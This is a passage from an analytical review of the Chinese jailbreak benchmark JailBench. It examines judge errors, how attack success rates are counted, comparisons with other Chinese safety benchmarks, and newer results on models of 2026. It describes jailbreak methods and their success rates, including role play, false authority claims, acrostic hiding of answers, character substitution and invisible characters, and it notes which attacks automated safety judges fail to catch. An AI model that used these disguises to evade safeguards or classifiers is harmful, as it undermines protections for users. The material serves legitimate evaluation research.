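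The judge flagged 3.2% of the answers to the plain seed questions, so at most 3.2% of those answers were false alarms. It flagged none of InternLM2-7B's 540 answers. But answers to jailbreak prompts are harder to classify, because the templates can produce fiction, half-answers and rambling, while plain questions usually get plain refusals. If a judge caught 90% of harmful answers and also flagged 30% of harmless ones, a true ASR of 48% would be measured as 59%.

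An error of that kind would not explain the rise from 3.2%, but it could easily distort the comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail on exactly half of the prompts. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it wrongly flags more harmless answers from the first and misses more harmful answers from the second, so the reported ASRs are 60% and 46%. This false gap of 14 points is about twice the difference between the larger and smaller models in JailBench, and more than three times the difference between the Chinese models and the rest. Checking a few hundred answers from each model by hand would have shown whether the judge's errors differed between models.

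### Missing measurements

The scores are less precise than they look because the 10,800 prompts share 20 templates. If the prompts were independent, an ASR of 59% would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. But if the templates' success rates on one model had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin for predicting that model's ASR on other templates of the same kind would be about nine points. The paper does not report results for each template, so readers cannot calculate the real margin.

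The reported figures also leave out the share of questions that at least one template broke, which is what a persistent user would care about. GPT-4's ASR of 34.5% means that an average of 6.9 of the 20 templates worked on each question, but that share could be anywhere from about a third to 100%. If every template broke the same questions, a user who tried all 20 would have got harmful answers to about a third of the questions. If seven templates worked almost every time and the other 13 almost never did, the user could have got a harmful answer to every question.

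The paper doesn't give version dates for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI updated several times under the same names. It also doesn't give the settings used to generate the models' answers, though these may matter less than the versions. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried a range of settings on two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings.

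The test has no harmless questions, so InternLM2-7B's perfect score on the seed set could reflect good judgement or a habit of refusing anything sensitive. *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* includes prompts designed to reveal wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers. Running a similar set alongside the 540 seed questions would have shown which low-scoring models also refuse ordinary users' harmless questions.

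## How the results compare with other Chinese benchmarks and newer models

Liu and colleagues claim that JailBench has the highest attack success rate (ASR) against ChatGPT of any existing Chinese benchmark. They report 73.86% for JailBench, 53.09% for Flames, a 2023 benchmark, and 19.60% or less for four others. The caption says "we measure", but the figures for the other five benchmarks all match results that other teams had already published, and those teams did not all measure the same thing.

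### What the six figures count

*FLAMES* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists three of the older figures in one table: its own 53.09%, 3.1% from *CValues* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), and 1.63% for Safety-prompts, the 100,000 prompts that accompany *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The other two figures come from *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) and *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the multilingual set XSafety.

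| Benchmark | "ASR" against ChatGPT | What the figure counts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-prompts | 1.63% | Unsafe answers, with political topics left out | InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model |
| CValues | 3.10% | Unsafe answers to 1,300 prompts | Majority vote of three people |
| XSafety | 15.90% | Unsafe answers, averaged over nine languages other than English | Mostly ChatGPT itself |
| SafetyBench | 19.60% | Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions | Answer key |
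| Flames | 53.09% | Answers that fell short of "harmless" | Two people, with an expert for disagreements |
| JailBench | 73.86% | Harmful answers to questions with jailbreak templates attached | Not named |

ChatGPT answered 80.4% of SafetyBench's Chinese questions correctly, so the 19.6% figure is its error rate, not an attack success rate (ASR). SafetyBench has no adversarial prompts, so a wrong answer shows poor knowledge or judgement rather than a successful jailbreak. Random guessing would be right 36.7% of the time, which by the same arithmetic gives an "ASR" of 63.3%, well above the Flames figure.

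Multiple-choice results can still help predict behaviour. Zhang, Lei and colleagues turned 70 of their harder questions into ordinary requests for six models, and the models' multiple-choice accuracy correlated at 0.91 with how often they answered safely. But the failure rates in the two formats were far apart. Baichuan-chat-13B got 77% of the multiple-choice questions wrong but gave unsafe answers to only 24% of the open requests. In CValues, Xu, Liu and colleagues used the same safety questions in both formats and also found mismatches. Ziya-LLaMA-13B chose the wrong option 8.2% of the time (leaving out cases where it declined to choose) but wrote unsafe answers to 22.2% of the questions. Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-7B chose the wrong option more often (9.6%) than it wrote unsafe answers (4.7%).

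XSafety's 15.9% figure for ChatGPT is an average across languages, including Bengali (37.4%) and Japanese (21.0%). ChatGPT's rate in Chinese was 8.1%, so a comparison of Chinese benchmarks should use that figure instead.

Flames, the closest rival, defines failure more broadly. Annotators scored each answer from 1 to 3, and only a 3 counted as harmless. To earn a 3, a model had to point out the harm in the question and avoid adding to it. In one example, a user who drank a colleague's milk tea without asking wants to know how to quench a lingering thirst. ChatGPT suggested water and coconut water. The annotators agreed that it had given no immoral advice but faulted it for ignoring the colleague. That answer would hardly count as a successful attack under JailBench's definition of ASR.

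Huang, Liu and colleagues report the share of 3s and the average mark in each of five domains, so the share of 1s can be calculated. For ChatGPT, it was about 6% in fairness, 12% in morality and 23% in safety. In the two domains with no middle mark, it was 54% for legality and 45% for data protection. Averaged over the five domains, as Flames does for its overall score, the share is 28%, little more than half of the published 53.09%.

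The choice matters for JailBench's claim. Three models appear in both papers:

| Model | Flames, answers short of "harmless" | Flames, answers with the lowest mark (recalculated) | JailBench, ASR with templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | 53.1% | 28% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4 | 60.0% | 32% | 34.5% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 63.7% | 35% | 58.8% |

Under the counting rule that Liu and colleagues accepted for their comparison, JailBench is harder than Flames for ChatGPT but easier for GPT-4 and ChatGLM3-6B. If only the lowest mark counts, JailBench is harder for all three, though barely for GPT-4. ChatGPT is the safest of the three on Flames and the least safe on JailBench. OpenAI updated its models between the two tests, so different versions may explain part of this.

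The two benchmarks with the lowest figures in the comparison, Safety-prompts and CValues, both went beyond blunt questions. About 30% of Safety-prompts consists of "instruction attacks", such as role play or an order to ignore the question and repeat a harmful sentence. GPT-3.5-Turbo itself generated the 100,000 prompts from human examples. For CValues, paid workers attacked an early version of Alibaba's chatbot ChatPLUG, and the team kept questions that had worked. ChatGPT then answered 96.9% of them safely. Prompts that get unsafe answers from one chatbot can evidently be easy for another, so a benchmark's difficulty may depend on which model is tested.

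### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the prompts and judge must measure those quantities accurately. In their medical example, someone would violate the first condition by calling a new treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Comparing SafetyBench's wrong answers with JailBench's harmful ones is the same kind of mistake. Flames and JailBench are more alike, since both use free-text answers, but they define failure differently.

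Two otherwise similar studies can report very different attack success rates if they judge answers differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 English requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only looked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes were harmless. Of 50 answers from Vicuna-7B that the team reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English.

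Liu and colleagues also compared one of the eight attacks, DeepInception, with their own method. They report an ASR of 10.7% for it on Vicuna-7B. Nguyen and colleagues got 78%, 32% or 0% on the same model, depending on which of three judges they used. The two teams used different questions and probably different languages, so the different results don't prove that JailBench's judge was wrong. But a reader who compared 10.7% with 78% could easily mistake a difference between judges for a difference between benchmarks.

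JailBench's own results provide the most like-for-like comparison. On the same 540 questions, ChatGPT's ASR was 7.8% without templates and 73.9% with them. Both figures are the share of individual prompts that succeeded, so repeated tries at a question don't inflate them.

The 7.8% is also close to the 8.1% that ChatGPT scored in Chinese on XSafety, so JailBench's plain questions were probably no harder than some older ones. Nearly all of JailBench's extra difficulty comes from the templates, which might well have produced a similar ASR with questions from CValues or Safety-prompts. Liu and colleagues do not report testing this, though it would have separated the quality of their questions from the strength of their attacks.

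A low failure rate on plain questions is also weak evidence that a model will stay safe when a user keeps asking. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B. With one answer to each, none of the three judges recorded a success. With 100 answers to each, the strictest judge recorded at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. The models in JailBench that almost never failed a plain question may have been less reliable than their results suggested.

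### Whether JailBench was the first

Liu and colleagues call JailBench the first comprehensive Chinese benchmark for "deep-seated" vulnerabilities in language models. Whether it was the first depends on what "comprehensive" and "deep-seated" mean, because Chinese models had already been tested with disguised requests before 2025. Flames, which appeared more than a year earlier, in 2023, had 2,251 hand-written prompts and described itself as the first highly adversarial benchmark in Chinese. Its writers hid the harmful purpose in a story, or asked for a list of things to avoid in order to learn what those things were. They kept a prompt only if at least one model gave a bad answer to it. Safety-prompts, which is older still, included simpler instruction attacks.

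JailBench added automation, which gave it more prompts than Flames. Flames prompts cost about 10 yuan each to write, and at that rate JailBench's 10,800 prompts would have cost about 108,000 yuan. JailBench's taxonomy is also finer, with 40 categories compared with the 12 that Liu and colleagues count for Flames. JailBench includes each question with and without a template, so it can measure how much the disguise contributes. Flames does not allow this comparison because the malice in its prompts is part of the wording.

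Flames has about four times as many distinct questions as JailBench, which has 540. Its team trained and released an automatic scorer that agreed with human marks 79.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for GPT-4, so other researchers can use the same scorer. The team published only 1,000 of its prompts and held back the rest so that developers could not train on them. JailBench covers more categories and is easier to extend, but its claim to be the first is better supported for its method than for its subject.

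### Newer Chinese models

C-SafeQA, which Yang and colleagues released in September 2026, is the most useful recent counterpart to JailBench. They divided an internal safety policy into 269 specific risks and wrote a question and a statement for each, mostly by hand, for a total of 538 base queries. They then disguised these using 21 methods, of which 12 suit both forms and 9 suit only statements, producing 12 × 538 + 9 × 269 = 8,877 transformed queries.

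Four large Chinese models each answered all 9,415 queries once, with no external safety filter and their step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. Three other models labelled the 37,660 answers as safe, unsafe or disputed, and a fourth reviewed the cases where they disagreed. Human experts checked samples of 20% to 80%, using larger samples where the models had disagreed more. The rates below leave out the 465 disputed answers.

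| Model | Unsafe answers, base queries | Unsafe answers, transformed queries | Unsafe answers of medium or high practical use, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.93% | 11.68% | 4.24% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.12% | 13.65% | 5.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.35% | 24.87% | 13.66% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.86% | 30.05% | 18.55% |

As in JailBench, models that rarely fail a plain query fail much more often when it is disguised, with the average failure rate rising from 1.8% to 20.1%. Also as in JailBench, the models' ranking on plain queries only partly predicts their ranking on disguised ones. Kimi-K2.5 did better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on the plain queries but worse on the disguised ones. Another team found this pattern with different questions, attacks and models, so it is unlikely to be specific to JailBench's 20 templates.

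The last column indicates how much practical help the harmful answers gave, which JailBench leaves unclear. Fewer than 40% of Qwen3.5's unsafe answers had medium or high practical value, compared with about 65% of Kimi-K2.5's.

The unsafe rate depended heavily on the kind of disguise. Pooling the published counts for the four models gives a rate of about 12% for role play, fictional scenes and false claims of authority, which resemble the published attacks that JailBench's templates were developed from. The rate was about 39% for methods that hide, split or encode the text. The most effective of these, at 91%, hid a short harmful answer in the first characters of successive lines. Large models of 2026 seem to resist the familiar disguises fairly well and requests that look like a word puzzle much less well.

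C-SafeQA's 20.1% and JailBench's 59.0% cannot be compared to measure how much safer Chinese models have become, because the two benchmarks have no questions or models in common and use different policies and judges. JailBench kept the 20 most effective templates from a large pool, while C-SafeQA reports all 21 of its methods, including weak ones. Even within the Qwen family, the comparison would be between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 397-billion-parameter one. Newer models probably are more resistant to old templates, but measuring the difference would require running the same prompts, with the same judge, on old and new models. Researchers could still do this, since most of JailBench's 13 models have downloadable weights. They would have to allow for JailBench's prompts having been public since early 2025, because the prompts may be in training data.

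C-SafeQA's transformed set contains a larger share of statements than its base set, so Yang and colleagues do not treat the gap in scores between the two sets as the exact effect of the disguises. The scores also don't show how the models behave with reasoning switched on, or how their successors behave. One successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was among the models that labelled the answers.

Yang and colleagues also used the labelled answers to test seven automated safety judges. On the transformed queries, the judges caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe answers. The reference labels give an ASR of 20%, but calculations from the judges' error rates show that WildGuard would have reported about 7% and PolyGuard about 64% for the same answers. YuFeng-XGuard would have reported 23%, but only because its false alarms offset the 36% of unsafe answers it missed. When text was hidden in the first characters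 of lines, no judge caught more than about 26% of the unsafe answers. A benchmark that relied on one of these judges would have rated this attack, its most effective, as one of its weakest. Since even purpose-built safety classifiers made these errors on Chinese answers, it is more important to know who judged JailBench.

### Disguises and conversations outside JailBench

JailBench's templates add text around a question without changing its characters. People writing in Chinese often change characters to get past a filter. *CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests four ways of doing this: spelling a sensitive word in Latin letters, swapping in characters that sound or look alike, mixing in emoji or other symbols, and inserting invisible characters. Its comparison of earlier benchmarks lists JailBench as covering none of the four.

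CSSBench tested ten models of at most 8 billion parameters and reports overall ASRs from 30.58% for Qwen3-8B to 47.38% for MiniCPM4-0.5B. These figures combine free-text answers with multiple-choice and true-or-false items, so they too are hard to compare with JailBench's. They also differ from the average of the six domain scores, although the domains are about the same size. Hunyuan-1.8B, for instance, averages 31% across the domains but has an overall ASR of 41%, presumably because the overall figure weights the three formats differently. The order of models with similar overall scores is therefore doubtful.

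Unlike JailBench, CSSBench also includes 250 harmless queries that only sound sensitive. Zhou, Yan and colleagues found that several models seemed safe mainly because they refused many of these queries too.

JailBench also tests only single messages. A real user can begin innocently and approach the harmful request over several turns, so a model that resists all of JailBench's templates could still comply in a longer exchange. SafeDialBench, which Cao, Jing and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tests multi-turn dialogues with a range of jailbreak attacks.

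Later papers have mostly used JailBench as a point of reference. Srivastava and colleagues recommend it for audits, and Yang and colleagues cite it as related work. Zhou, Yan and colleagues include it in their table of earlier benchmarks and cite it among tests that use "unperturbed" queries. That description is accurate for spelling but leaves out JailBench's templates. The experiments in C-SafeQA and CSSBench use those benchmarks' own prompts, so their results do not show how newer models would perform on JailBench.
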